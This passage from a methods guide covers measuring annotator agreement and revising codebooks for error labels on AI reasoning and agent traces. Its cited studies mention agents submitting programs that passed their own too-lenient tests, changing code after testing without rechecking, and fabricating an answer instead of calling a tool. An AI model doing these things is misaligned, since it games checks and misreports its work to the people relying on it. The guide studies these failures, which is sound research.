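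The mean kappa is 0.58, but the kappa for the question about unsupported claims, the one closest to a hallucination label, is well below that. Sun and colleagues explain that whether an annotator finds every invented value in a long transcript depends on how strict the annotator is. Half of the conversations in the sample were failures, and the researchers made sure that both answers occurred for every question. This was sensible, but a random sample with fewer unsupported claims could give a different kappa, as the calculation above shows.

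The level of detail matters as well. In Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, two neurologists sorted 149 patients into four classes: certain, probable, possible and doubtful multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for 64 patients, or 43%. From the published table, we can calculate agreement in three ways:

- With all four classes, kappa is 0.21.
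- After merging "certain" with "probable" and "possible" with "doubtful", it is 0.41.
- With all four classes but partial credit for near misses (a weighted kappa with squared distances), it is 0.52.

None of these is wrong. The neurologists often disagreed about how certain a diagnosis was, but less often about whether the disease was likely. Partial credit makes sense for their classes because the classes have an order. Most error categories have no order, though a severity scale does. Categories can be merged in any taxonomy, and merging also raised agreement in the accident study by Ergai and colleagues. A paper that reports agreement on broad groups should not draw conclusions about the fine categories inside them.

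### Several labels and overlapping passages

If annotators may give a trace several categories, researchers have to decide how to score a partial match, such as when one annotator marks "calculation" and "omission" and another marks only "calculation".

| Comparison | Method | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | the sets must be identical | 0 |
| Hamming | share of all 14 categories on which they agree | 13/14 = 0.93 |
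| Jaccard | categories both chose ÷ categories either chose | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| MASI | Jaccard, reduced by a third if one set contains the other and by two thirds if they only overlap | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Jaccard and MASI suit error categories better than Hamming because they ignore categories that neither annotator chose. But they don't correct for chance. In Menzner and Leidner's simulations, annotators who chose half of the categories at random had an average MASI similarity of 0.55. The usual solution is to turn the similarity into a distance (1 minus the score) and use that in Krippendorff's alpha.

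Annotators who highlight passages instead of labelling fixed steps can disagree about where an error begins and ends. In the first step of the pen trace, one annotator might highlight "3 pens are free" and another "so 3 pens are free". James describes the common approach, which treats one person's passages as predictions and the other's as the correct answers, then calculates F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This F1 equals positive agreement. If passages must match exactly, these two annotators score 0. If we count words instead, one highlighted four and the other five, with four in common, so F1 is (2 × 4) ÷ (4 + 5) = 0.89. An F1 for passages is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the matching rule.

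F1 does not correct for chance agreement, which matters more when annotators highlight a large part of the text. A measure called gamma corrects for it by finding the best pairing of the two annotators' passages, then counting differences in position and category, and adjusting for the differences expected by chance. Gamma takes more computation and is harder to explain, so it is probably best reported alongside F1.

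### Finding errors and naming them

As in the accident studies, agreement on which steps are wrong and agreement on how to categorize the errors need separate figures, each corrected for chance. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 steps and each marks 50 as wrong, with 30 steps marked by both. They give 24 of those 30 the same category, out of five equally common categories.

| What is compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
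| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether each step is wrong | 96.0% | 0.58 |
| Kind of error, on the 30 steps both marked | 80.0% | 0.75 |
| Both at once, with "no error" as a sixth category | 95.4% | 0.53 |

Judging by kappa, the annotators had more trouble agreeing on which errors were there than on what to call them. They are fairly good at naming errors they have both found, but each overlooks or rejects 20 errors that the other marked, so rewriting the category definitions would help them little. Judging by the raw figures alone, naming the errors would seem harder. The high raw figures have the same cause as the agreement among O'Connor's aviators about accident codes that didn't apply.

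The stage at which researchers calculate agreement can matter more than the formula. If the annotators in the 14-category example discussed their 50 disagreements and settled 40 of them, they would agree on 90% of traces and kappa would rise from 0.46 to 0.89. The codebook would be no clearer, so the earlier figure is the better guide for another team. Discarding contested cases before the calculation also raises kappa.

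### How uncertain the figures are

A kappa from 100 traces is an estimate, and another 100 traces would give a different one. The standard formula for the error of Fleiss' kappa is no help. Gwet, in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, shows that it is invalid for confidence intervals, and Zapf and colleagues found in simulations that such intervals contained the true value much less often than they should. They recommend the bootstrap instead:

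1. From the 100 traces, draw 100 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep all the annotators' labels for a trace together.
2. Calculate kappa or alpha for this new sample.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and sort the results. The 95% interval runs from about the 25th value to the 975th.

Krippendorff proposed a different bootstrap method for alpha that draws pairs of labels instead of whole items. When Zapf and colleagues tried it with 100 observations, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time. The steps in a trace are also related, so a team that labels many steps per trace should draw whole traces instead of individual steps.

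Intervals for a single category's kappa are often very wide. If two annotators each use a category for ten of 100 traces, with seven in common, they agree on 94 traces in total, the expected agreement is 0.82, and kappa is 0.67. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, so the category could be close to useless or excellent. With ten times as many traces and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 0.59 to 0.75. The kappa of 0.46 for all 14 categories together has a narrower interval, about 0.36 to 0.57, with only 100 traces.

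A team with 14 categories and 100 traces will see most categories fewer than ten times, so it can't rank them by agreement. It could add traces that are likely to contain the rare errors, as long as it reports doing so, because kappa depends on how common an error is in the sample.

These intervals also show only how much kappa might change with other traces, not with other annotators. In the study by Sun and colleagues, kappa for reworking the answer ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across pairs of experts who all read the same conversations. A study with only two annotators cannot show this variation.

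### Where the 0.6 threshold comes from

Many papers describe a kappa above 0.6 as "substantial". The word comes from Landis and Koch, who divided the scale as follows:

| Kappa | Label |
| --- | --- |
| below 0 | poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | almost perfect |

They offered no evidence for the divisions, called them "clearly arbitrary", and introduced them as benchmarks for discussing one example, the two neurologists. Later writers have applied the bands more widely. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, for instance, presents them as a guideline for practitioners. There are also other scales, including one by Joseph Fleiss, after whom Fleiss' kappa is named, in which everything from 0.40 to 0.75 is "fair to good".

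No fixed threshold can work for every study, because kappa depends on more than the annotators' skill. Two annotators who each mislabel 10% of traces would pass a threshold of 0.6 if half of the traces contained the error, but fall far below it if only 5% did. Kappa also depends on the number of categories. If two annotators are each right 85% of the time, all categories are equally common, and mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong categories, kappa is 0.49 with two categories and 0.69 with ten.

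The bands make even less sense for AC1, because it is often much higher than kappa for the same labels. The annotators who never chose the same category have an AC1 of 0.84, which would count as "almost perfect" agreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the bands to AC1.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that how much agreement is enough depends on what the labels are for. A team that wants to know which of two errors is more common can accept a moderate kappa if one is five times as frequent as the other. The same kappa would be too low to show that a new model makes 10% fewer errors of some kind. A team can check whether agreement is high enough by repeating the main analysis with each annotator's labels separately. If the conclusion changes, agreement is too low for that conclusion, whatever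 band the kappa falls in.

### What a paper should report

- the number of traces, how the researchers chose them, and how many annotators independently labelled each one;
- the full list of categories, including unused ones, and whether annotators had to consider every category for every trace;
- the unit compared (trace, step, passage or yes-or-no cell) and the rule for partial matches;
- raw agreement and one chance-corrected measure, chosen before seeing the results;
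- how often each annotator used each category, and the agreement for each category;
- separate figures for whether there is an error and for what kind it is;
- agreement before any discussion, with contested cases included;
- bootstrap confidence intervals;
- the original labels from each annotator, so that others can calculate a different measure.

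## Finding out why annotators disagree and revising the codebook

A team should read the disagreements before changing anything, because a low kappa doesn't show why annotators disagree, and the remedy depends on the cause. Clearer definitions won't help an annotator who was tired, for example, and more training won't help two annotators who are following different lines of the same codebook.

### Reading a confusion table

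A confusion table counts how often each pair of labels occurs together. In this invented example, two annotators each sorted the same 100 errors into four categories. The rows show the first annotator's choices and the columns show the second's.

| | Wrong value | Unsupported inference | Unsupported claim | Contradicts the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong value | 24 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
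| Unsupported inference | 9 | 13 | 8 | 0 |
| Unsupported claim | 0 | 7 | 17 | 1 |
| Contradicts the question | 1 | 0 | 1 | 17 |

They agree on the 71 errors along the diagonal, and kappa is 0.61. The other 29 errors fall into three patterns:

- One-way confusion: the first annotator chose "unsupported inference" for nine errors that the second called "wrong value", but the reverse happened only once. The annotators probably have different rules for some kind of step, such as rounding 2.5 pens up to 3. If the second annotator adopted the first one's rule for those nine errors, kappa would rise to 0.73.
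- Two-way confusion: the annotators mixed up unsupported inferences and unsupported claims 15 times, about equally in both directions. Neither seems to have a consistent rule, so the definitions probably overlap.
- Scattered cells: the last four disagreements are all in different cells and look like slips.

These patterns only suggest where to look, and someone still has to read the errors. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lists the steps on which two annotators differ. If someone renames a label, the tool keeps and marks the answers that used the old name, which helps during revision. The paper reports only one agreement test, a tiny one in which two models gave 22 answers each.

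### Five sources of disagreement

| Source | Typical sign | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carelessness | an annotator corrects the label on a second reading | training on practice traces, with feedback |
| Missing knowledge | one annotator knows a fact that the other doesn't | expert annotators or reference material |
| Overlapping definitions | each annotator can quote a definition that fits | a priority rule, or merging the categories |
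| Information absent from the trace | both annotators are guessing about something unrecorded | extra context, or a "cannot tell" label |
| More than one defensible answer | same definition, same evidence, different judgement | several labels, or a record of how opinions were spread |

A simple way to start is to have both annotators relabel the disputed steps a week later, unmarked and mixed with other steps. If one annotator now agrees with the other, that annotator's first label may have been a slip. But annotators also change their labels when two definitions fit equally well. If the changes go in both directions between the same two categories, the codebook is the more likely cause.

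Annotators who still disagree should each quote the passage that shows the error and the line of the codebook that applies, before seeing each other's reasons. Suppose a trace about Python assumes that a list's `sort` method returns the sorted list, when it actually sorts the list in place and returns `None`. An annotator who doesn't know this will miss the error, however clearly the codebook defines it. Reference material can sometimes replace an expert, and even ProcessBench's doctoral-level annotators needed reference solutions.

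The tax claim in the pen trace is an example of missing information. If the full task names the city where Maya is shopping, the annotators should see it. Otherwise they need the "cannot tell" label. Developers of agents can often supply the instructions and tool messages as extra context, but these won't show whether a model misread the pen offer or rounded carelessly.

Some disagreements remain after all of this, and for these the team should keep every annotator's label, as MP-Bench does. The team can then report counts as ranges. If all three annotators label 40 steps as unsupported inferences, and only one or two do so for another 15, the range is 40 to 55. A majority vote would give a single number, but it would treat slips, gaps in knowledge and differences of opinion alike.

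### Overlapping definitions in TRAIL

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 agent traces with 841 errors, labelled using about 20 categories. The agents were answering research questions or fixing software bugs. Annotators labelled spans, which each record one unit of activity, such as a call to a model or a tool.

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the categories as hard to tell apart. "Goal Deviation", a planning error, means that "the system deviated from the task or the subtask". "Instruction Non-compliance", a reasoning error, means that it "failed to perform the task provided and instead did something else". In one trace, the model was supposed to call a search agent but made up an answer instead. The annotations give this span both labels, with high impact for the first and medium for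 the second, so an error count would include the same mistake twice.

The obvious fix, merging the two categories, would group abandoned tasks with formatting omissions. In another trace, for example, the only labelled error is a missing marker at the end of a plan. It is also labelled "Instruction Non-compliance", although the agent did the task and got a perfect overall score. TRAIL already has a category for formatting errors, so the codebook could first move such cases there and then merge what is left. Alternatively, a priority rule could reserve "Instruction Non-compliance" for cases in which the annotator can quote the broken instruction.

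The labeled location of errors is also inconsistent. One agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. For two of these calls, the error label is on the tool's span, and for the next two it is on the span of the model that wrote the arguments. A convention for which span to label is enough to fix this. Labeling the model's span makes more sense, because the model made the mistake and the tool only returned the resulting error.

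A third example looks like carelessness. The annotation marks an agent's behavior as "Resource Abuse" for repeating the same search with an empty query. The trace contains two searches with different, sensible wording, and the agent broadened the second after an error message advised it to. A second reader who checked the annotation against the quoted span would have caught the mistake.

Madvil and colleagues give examples but don't estimate how common these problems are. They also work for Deepchecks, which was testing its own evaluation software on TRAIL, so they had a reason to blame the labels for some mismatches. But the traces are public, so anyone can check the examples.

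TRAIL's evidence of reliability is weak. Deshpande and colleagues report no kappa. Reviewers checked 63 of the traces and changed about 5% of the spans, which they treat as a sign of high agreement. But the reviewers could see the original labels, and only 29% of TRAIL's spans contain an error. If the reviewed traces were typical and every change involved a span with an error, reviewers changed nearly a fifth of those spans. Resource Abuse accounted for a third of the changes in the software traces. Its description mentions repeated tool calls, and a codebook should specify how many are too many.

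### Auditing the written rules

When an annotator's label differs from a reference label, teams often assume that the annotator is wrong. *When F1 Is Not Enough* sets out an audit that also considers the codebook and the reference label. It first finds the categories with the worst results and uses a confusion table to see where their items went. A researcher then reads five to ten items for each pattern and classifies the cause:

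- If the written rule clearly supports the reference label, the annotator made an error.
- If the rule supports the annotator, or similar items have different reference labels, the reference labels are doubtful.
- If the rules are incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and clearer wording would fix them, the codebook has a defect.
- If settling the case would require a new criterion, experts in the subject have to make that choice.

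Only the third finding leads to a rewrite, and only if the same problem recurs in most of the items. This restriction is useful because one can always raise agreement by writing rules that reproduce doubtful labels.

The audit's two test cases were political codebooks, with a language model as the annotator. One codebook sorts news reports of violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. Of the reports labelled "Other", the model put only 42% in that category and 30% under "Assassination". The codebook told annotators to use "Other" for whatever did not fit elsewhere, which gave them little guidance on what did belong there. The "Assassination" entry covered any body found with bullet wounds, even if nothing suggested that the killer had singled out the victim. The revised entries specify when "Other" applies and require evidence of targeting for "Assassination".

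The researchers then tested the new wording on 1,045 reports that had played no part in the revision. F1, which here combines precision and recall, changed as follows:

| Category | Original codebook | Revised codebook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Riot (entry unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Assassination | 0.75 | 0.78 (could be chance) |
| Average of all 12 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The average hardly changed, partly because other categories got worse. F1 for government attacks on civilians fell from about 0.47 to 0.40, calculated from the published precision and recall. The researchers had left that entry unchanged because its reference labels were inconsistent. For example, some reports of security forces destroying militants' hideouts were labeled as attacks on civilians, while nearly identical ones were labeled as attacks on fighters. A team that revises one boundary should therefore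 check every category afterwards.

The audit also replaced the category names with codes such as L001, so the model had to rely on the definitions alone. With the names hidden, F1 for "Other" on the development reports was 0.24 with the original wording and 0.42 with the revised wording. With the names visible, the figures were 0.40 and 0.57. The original definition evidently added little to the name "Other". Hiding the names could also work with human annotators, who may likewise follow a familiar name instead of reading the definition.

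### A codebook entry for "unsupported inference"

The two-way confusion in the first table was between unsupported inferences and unsupported claims. This entry tries to separate them.

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Definition | The step presents a conclusion as following from something in the question, the supplied documents or the trace, but it does not follow. |
| Include | Conclusions that happen to be true but do not follow. Conclusions that need a further assumption which the trace does not state. |
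| Exclude | Sound reasoning from an earlier wrong result (use "inherited"). A wrong result for an expression written in the step (use "wrong value"). Suppositions that the trace goes on to test. Correct statements without reasons, if a reader can derive them from the question. Inferences that need only everyday knowledge, such as the number of hours in a day. |
| Example | The question offers a choice of train or bus. "The 9:00 train is full, so she must take the bus." A later train may have seats. |
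| Near miss | "No trains run today, so she must take the bus." The conclusion follows. If nothing supports the first half, use "unsupported claim". |
| Priority rule | If one more assumption would make the conclusion follow, check whether the step states it. If it does, label that assumption "unsupported claim", or "contradicts the question" if it does. If not, use "unsupported inference". Do not use two labels for the same gap. |
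| Evidence | Quote the premise and the conclusion. If you cannot quote both, do not use this category. |

Applied to the pen trace, the entry gives these labels:

- Step 1, "10/4 = 2.5, so 3 pens are free", is an unsupported inference. The conclusion would follow if part of a group earned a free pen, but the step doesn't state that assumption. "Wrong value" doesn't apply, because 10/4 is 2.5.
- Step 2, "She pays for 7", is inherited. If three of the ten pens were free, Maya would pay for seven.
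- Step 5, "Shops charge no tax on pens, so this stands", is an unsupported claim. If shops charge no tax, the answer does stand, so the problem is the premise.

Without the priority rule, annotators could reasonably disagree about step 5, since the word "so" makes it look like an inference and nothing in the question supports it.

A drawback of the rule is that if the model had written "Part of a group counts, so 3 pens are free", the label for step 1 would change to "contradicts the question", even though the underlying mistake might be the same. The counts therefore depend partly on how much of its reasoning a model writes down. Comparisons between a terse model and a wordy one should also include the combined total for these categories.

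### Calibration and its limits

Teams usually improve a codebook by trying it out, discussing the disagreements and trying again. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines why agents submitted incorrect finite-element programs that had passed the agents' own tests. Engineers use such programs to calculate things like stress in a structure. The researchers read more than 20 failed runs, drafted categories, had models apply them, and clarified the category boundaries where two of the models disagreed. They used Fleiss' kappa to decide when to stop, but don't say what value was good enough.

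Three models then independently applied the finished codebook to all 249 failed runs. Kappa for the six categories ranged from 0.55, for tests too lenient to detect an error, to 0.88, for changing a program after testing it and submitting the new version unchecked. Both categories are rare, so prevalence can't explain much of the difference. More likely, it is easier to see whether a program changed after its last test than to judge whether a test was too lenient. Revising a definition can make it clearer, but some categories require more judgement however well they are defined.

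People also agree more after talking. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied which parts of a prompt push a model towards a wrong word. Two annotators decided whether the analysis explained each failure and, if so, which pattern it showed. They labelled some cases, discussed the definitions, and labelled more. These are the results for programming problems, the only set with figures from both stages:

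| Decision | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the analysis explain the failure? | 47% of 19 cases | 88% of 34 cases |
| Which pattern does it show? | 58% of 12 cases | 83% of 24 cases |

The first increase is large enough to be convincing. The second could be due to chance, because the 95% intervals overlap, at 32% to 81% before and 64% to 93% after. The agreement figures are also raw percentages, not corrected for chance agreement. Tan and colleagues don't say whether the later cases were new. They probably were, since 19 and 34 add up to 53, about the number of programming failures the study reports as suitable for analysis.

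But the same two people labelled the new cases, and they had just talked. Suppose two annotators discuss step 1 of the pen trace and agree that bad rounding always counts as a wrong value. If neither writes this down, their kappa will rise but the codebook will be no better, because nobody else who downloads it can follow a rule it doesn't contain.

The second codebook in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, which covers how politicians claim credit for decisions at European summits, shows how large the effect may be. Its author reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision. Independent coders who later worked from the published codebook reached only about 0.43. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the audit found a contradiction in the codebook. Under one passage, statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something counted as merely descriptive,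 but under another, politicians could take credit for future actions. The original coders may have settled such cases among themselves.

### Testing the codebook on new annotators

To test the codebook, the team should recruit at least two people who took no part in the discussions, give them only the written codebook, and have them label traces that weren't used for revision. The team should write down their questions but not answer them during the test, since each one probably points to a gap in the text. Li and colleagues labelled the coding runs for CodeTracer themselves, but they published their full guidelines, including rules for edge cases, so an outside group could run this test on their work.

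The team needs to calculate agreement among the new annotators and agreement between them and the original team. If the new annotators disagree with each other, the codebook is unclear or the task needs knowledge they don't have. If they agree with each other but not with the original team, the codebook is clear but doesn't describe what the team does. The team then has to change either the codebook or its own labels.

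A codebook revised based on these results needs to be tested on new traces and, ideally, with new annotators. A rule that suits one annotator may confuse another. When the audit's researchers rewrote an entry in the credit codebook to fix one model's errors, F1 for that category rose by 0.044 for that model and fell by 0.029 for another.

The audit includes a rough calculation of how many items such a test needs. If a revision corrects k labels in a category and introduces no errors, the improvement divided by its standard error is about √k. An 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level requires a ratio of about 2.8, so k must be about 2.8², or 8. If the problem affects 8% of the items in a category, the test needs about 100 items from that category. The calculation assumes that the same annotator labels every item under both versions of the codebook. But people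 remember their earlier labels, so a team would need separate groups for the old and new versions. Differences between the groups would add noise, so eight corrected labels is a minimum.

### When merging costs too much

Merging "unsupported inference" and "unsupported claim" in the first table would raise agreement from 71% to 86% and kappa from 0.61 to 0.77, without any annotator having made a different judgment. Whether the higher agreement is worth losing the distinction depends on what the team wants to do with the labels.

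Suppose one model makes 30 unsupported claims and 10 unsupported inferences, and another makes 10 and 30. If the two categories are merged, both models have 40 errors, so they look the same. But a search tool might help the first model check its facts and would do little for the second. Even annotators who often confused the two categories would probably have noticed such a large difference between the models.

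Merging categories makes sense when they need the same repair and lead to similar harm, or when annotators can't tell from the trace which one applies, as with "careless" and "confused". A team loses nothing by merging those two. If the categories need different repairs, it is better to try a priority rule first and merge only if new annotators still can't apply the rule.

Categories that often occur together don't necessarily need merging. In the study by Hamdi and colleagues, 182 of the 249 failed runs had tests that covered too few situations, and 175 relied on checks too general to prove the answer right. Both problems occurred in 137 runs, close to the 128 we would expect if they were unrelated (182 × 175 ÷ 249). The two problems also need different repairs. An agent that tested its program only on a perfect cube should try other shapes, while one that checked only general properties,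 such as symmetry, should compare its results with known answers.

A team that merges categories should keep the original labels. If a later version of the codebook makes the distinction clearer, the team can then separate the categories again without rereading the traces.

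## Using language models as annotators

Most large trace studies now use language models to assign labels, mainly because people are too slow. A person would take over 1,000 hours to read the 3,211 failed debates that Pitre and colleagues classified, at the 20 minutes per run that annotators needed for AgentRx. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a model classified about 8,200 pieces of reasoning in roughly three minutes. But a model that misapplies a category will repeat the mistake thousands of times, so someone has to check its labels.

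### Checking the labels

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a sample that includes traces from every category the model used, as well as traces it labelled "no error" or "other".
2. Have at least two people label the sample independently, without seeing the model's labels.
3. Compare the model's agreement with each person to the people's agreement with each other. If two people reach a kappa of only 0.5, nobody should expect 0.8 from a model.
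4. For each category, count the traces that people moved out of it and the traces they moved into it.
5. If the instructions need changing, test the new version on a new sample.

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) let agents take one marshmallow at any time or wait for two. A model sorted the reasons that 14,025 agents gave for not waiting into seven categories, such as impulse and fatigue. Two of the researchers then checked 200 labels, 25 from each category and 25 that the model had marked as new or ambiguous. Kappa between the researchers and the model was 0.83. The rarest category made up only 0.8% of the labels, so a simple random sample of 200 would have contained one or two examples of it.

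Even so, 25 traces per category is too few to find what the model missed. The model labelled 5,158 traces "impulse". If 2% of those really belonged to the rarest category, that category would be about twice as large as reported, yet a sample of 25 would have a 60% chance of including none of them. People have to read many traces from the common categories to find missed examples of a rare one.

When a study compares several systems, people also have to check the model's labels for each system separately. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) tested ways for a cheap model to get advice from a stronger one. The model giving the advice also assigned MAST categories to over 1,600 failed runs, which was a good reason to check its labels. People agreed with the main category on 35 of 40 sampled runs. They agreed on 10 out of 10 for each of two comparison systems, 8 for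 the strong model working alone, and 7 for the researchers' own method. With ten runs per system, those differences could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out that the labels are less accurate for the new method.

For comparison, Sowietzki and colleagues cite the original test of MAST's model annotator, in which it agreed with experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. These two figures imply that agreement by chance would be about 74%, so the 94% probably counts yes-or-no answers for each category and isn't comparable with 35 out of 40. The kappa is good, though below the 0.88 between MAST's human experts.

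### Errors in one direction

The most detailed check of this kind is the 500-item study in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. The researchers took traces with correct answers, changed one step to introduce an error, and had the model continue from there. Suppose they changed a correct solution of the pen problem to say "3 pens are free". The model could continue in three ways:

- Silent bypass: it writes "She pays for 8" and gets $26, without mentioning the error.
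- Self-correction: it writes "Wait, only 2 are free" and gets $26.
- Error propagation: it has Maya pay for 7 pens and gets $29.

A keyword rule labelled the easier continuations and a language model labelled the rest. Two people independently labelled 500 continuations without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on 97.4% (kappa 0.93), so the definitions were clear enough for people to apply. After they settled their disagreements, their labels matched the automatic ones on only 76.0%.

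Most of the mismatches went in one direction. Of the 119 continuations labelled as self-correction, people changed 86 to silent bypass, and they changed only 13 the other way. This reduces the self-corrections in the sample from 119 to about 46. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the reduction across the whole dataset may be smaller.

The likely cause is one clause in the model's instructions that counted a continuation as self-correction if it used the right value, even without mentioning the error. When the researchers tried four versions of the instructions on the 15,336 continuations without error propagation, the share labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The version with the strictest definition of self-correction matched people on 84% of the sampled continuations it covered, against 63% for the version used in production.

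The mistake also affected comparisons between kinds of error. According to the automatic labels, models corrected errors introduced by contradicting a fact more often than any other kind. People checked 31 of these supposed self-corrections and found that all 31 were silent bypasses.

The labels for error propagation were much better and matched human labels 96.2% of the time. Most of the mismatches occurred because a program misread final answers, for instance by taking a stray letter "A" for the chosen option, so every automatic part of the process needs checking, not only the language model.

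### Why overall agreement hides the problem

Suppose 100 traces each contain an error, and the model that wrote them corrected 20 of those errors. Two model annotators each mislabel 16 traces. One mislabels as many corrected errors as uncorrected ones, while the other only mislabels uncorrected errors as corrected.

| | Balanced mistakes | One-sided mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected errors labelled "corrected" | 12 | 20 |
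| Corrected errors labelled "not corrected" | 8 | 0 |
| Uncorrected errors labelled "corrected" | 8 | 16 |
| Uncorrected errors labelled "not corrected" | 72 | 64 |
| Agreement with the true labels | 84% | 84% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Reported share of corrected errors | 20% | 36% |

The second annotator has the higher kappa but nearly doubles the reported frequency. Labelling more traces won't correct this, because the annotator's mistakes are one-sided and don't cancel out in the total.

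A human-labelled sample can fix the frequency estimate. Suppose the second annotator labels 1,000 such traces and calls 360 of them "corrected". People check 90 of the 360 and confirm 50. They also check a large sample of the other 640 and find no missed corrections. The best estimate is 360 × 50/90 = 200 corrected errors. This adjusts the total but not the individual labels, so anyone who wants to study the corrected errors themselves still needs better instructions for the annotator.

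### How many models must agree

Researchers often use several models and count an error only if enough of them report it. The number they require can change the results a lot. Suppose 30 of 100 traces contain a certain error, and each of four models independently detects it in half of those traces and wrongly reports it in 10% of the other 70. Researchers who require only one report will count about 52 traces with the error. If they require at least two, they will count about 24, and if they require at least three, about 10.

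Cemri and colleagues compared AdaMAST's categories, which a model had derived from traces, with the expert labels in TRAIL. Four models labelled 117 TRAIL traces, once with TRAIL's 20 hand-made categories and once with 29 from AdaMAST. Because the two lists differ, the researchers compared the results with the expert labels only on three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system errors. Kappa was 0.516 with TRAIL's categories and 0.682 with AdaMAST's.

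Surprisingly, the models matched the experts better with a different list of categories than with the one the experts had used. This may be because AdaMAST's categories are more specific. For example, TRAIL's single category for misread tool output corresponds to six AdaMAST categories, including one for misreading images or other media.

The 0.682, however, counts an area as present if any one of the four models reported an error in it. Stricter rules gave lower figures:

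| Models that must concur | Independent labels | Labels with quoted evidence and one round of discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 4 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

Cemri and colleagues give no figures for TRAIL's own categories under the stricter rules, so their result shows only that AdaMAST's categories match experts better when one report out of four is enough. The paper's other main figure, 0.725, was measured with two models required to agree and with the discussion included, so comparing it with 0.516 would mix three changes. A team should use one set of traces to choose how many models must report an error and another to measure agreement with experts, because otherwise it can pick the number that gives the best result.

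The test also provides little evidence about individual categories. On TRAIL's 20 categories, kappa between the models and the experts was only about 0.34. The defects in TRAIL's labels may explain some of the disagreement, but a match on three broad areas is still weak support for counts of 29 specific errors.

### Clear rules or a better model?

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that unclear rules cause more disagreement than the choice of model. They took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies and had 13 models label 100 texts for each. The three researchers labelled the same texts using the same codebooks, without discussing them. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha.

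| | Between people | Between people and models, except the oldest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven tasks with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven tasks with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Changing the task made a bigger difference than changing the model. The models also disagreed with each other far more on texts where the human annotators disagreed, which suggests that these texts, or the rules for annotating them, were ambiguous.

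For one task, the researchers then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between people and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. The people were relabelling texts they had already seen, using rules they had helped to write, so their improvement is probably exaggerated. The models' improvement is better evidence that the new rules helped, because the models carried no memory over from the first round.

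This is a strong argument for fixing the codebook before paying for a better model, and the effect of one clause on the self-correction labels also supports it. But the choice of model still matters. Two small models did worse with the longer codebook, perhaps because they couldn't follow it. The evidence is also limited to yes-or-no questions about political texts and one rewritten codebook. An agent's trace can run to a hundred steps, and a model that loses track of step 12 by step 90 will mislabel errors however clear the definitions are.

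### Using disagreement to direct expert time

If models tend to disagree where the rules are unclear, a team can send the cases they disagree on to its experts first. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring, with 29 labels for what a tutor was doing and one for "none". Six models labelled 6,595 remarks using an early codebook. Two experts then labelled 120 remarks on which the models disagreed, explaining each choice. They did not see the models' labels. Another model used the explanations to rewrite the codebook.

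The researchers compared this with other ways of revising the same codebook. The same six models applied each revised codebook to 4,032 new remarks that the experts had labelled.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy of the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version | | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Model's revisions, edited by experts | 0.9 hours | 52.0% or 53.7% |
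| Experts answer a model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts label and explain disputed remarks | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | about 300 hours, including other project work | 57.8% |

The model could not predict which side of a disputed boundary the experts would choose, so its revisions alone didn't help. Having experts edit those revisions was also a poor use of their time.

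The comparison with the six-month revision is less impressive than it looks because the experts did the three-hour exercise afterwards, when they already knew the material and had settled many hard cases. The test also measured how well models, rather than people, could use each codebook. An accuracy of 64.9% is still too low to trust the counts for most of the 30 labels without a human check. But for a team with experienced annotators and little time, labelling and explaining disputed cases looks like the best option.

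Some disagreements don't come from the codebook. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, gave three models the same definitions of failure, along with the final response and correct answer for each task. The models still disagreed about the specific causes of failure, perhaps because much of the evidence was in the trace, which they didn't have.

### Shared mistakes

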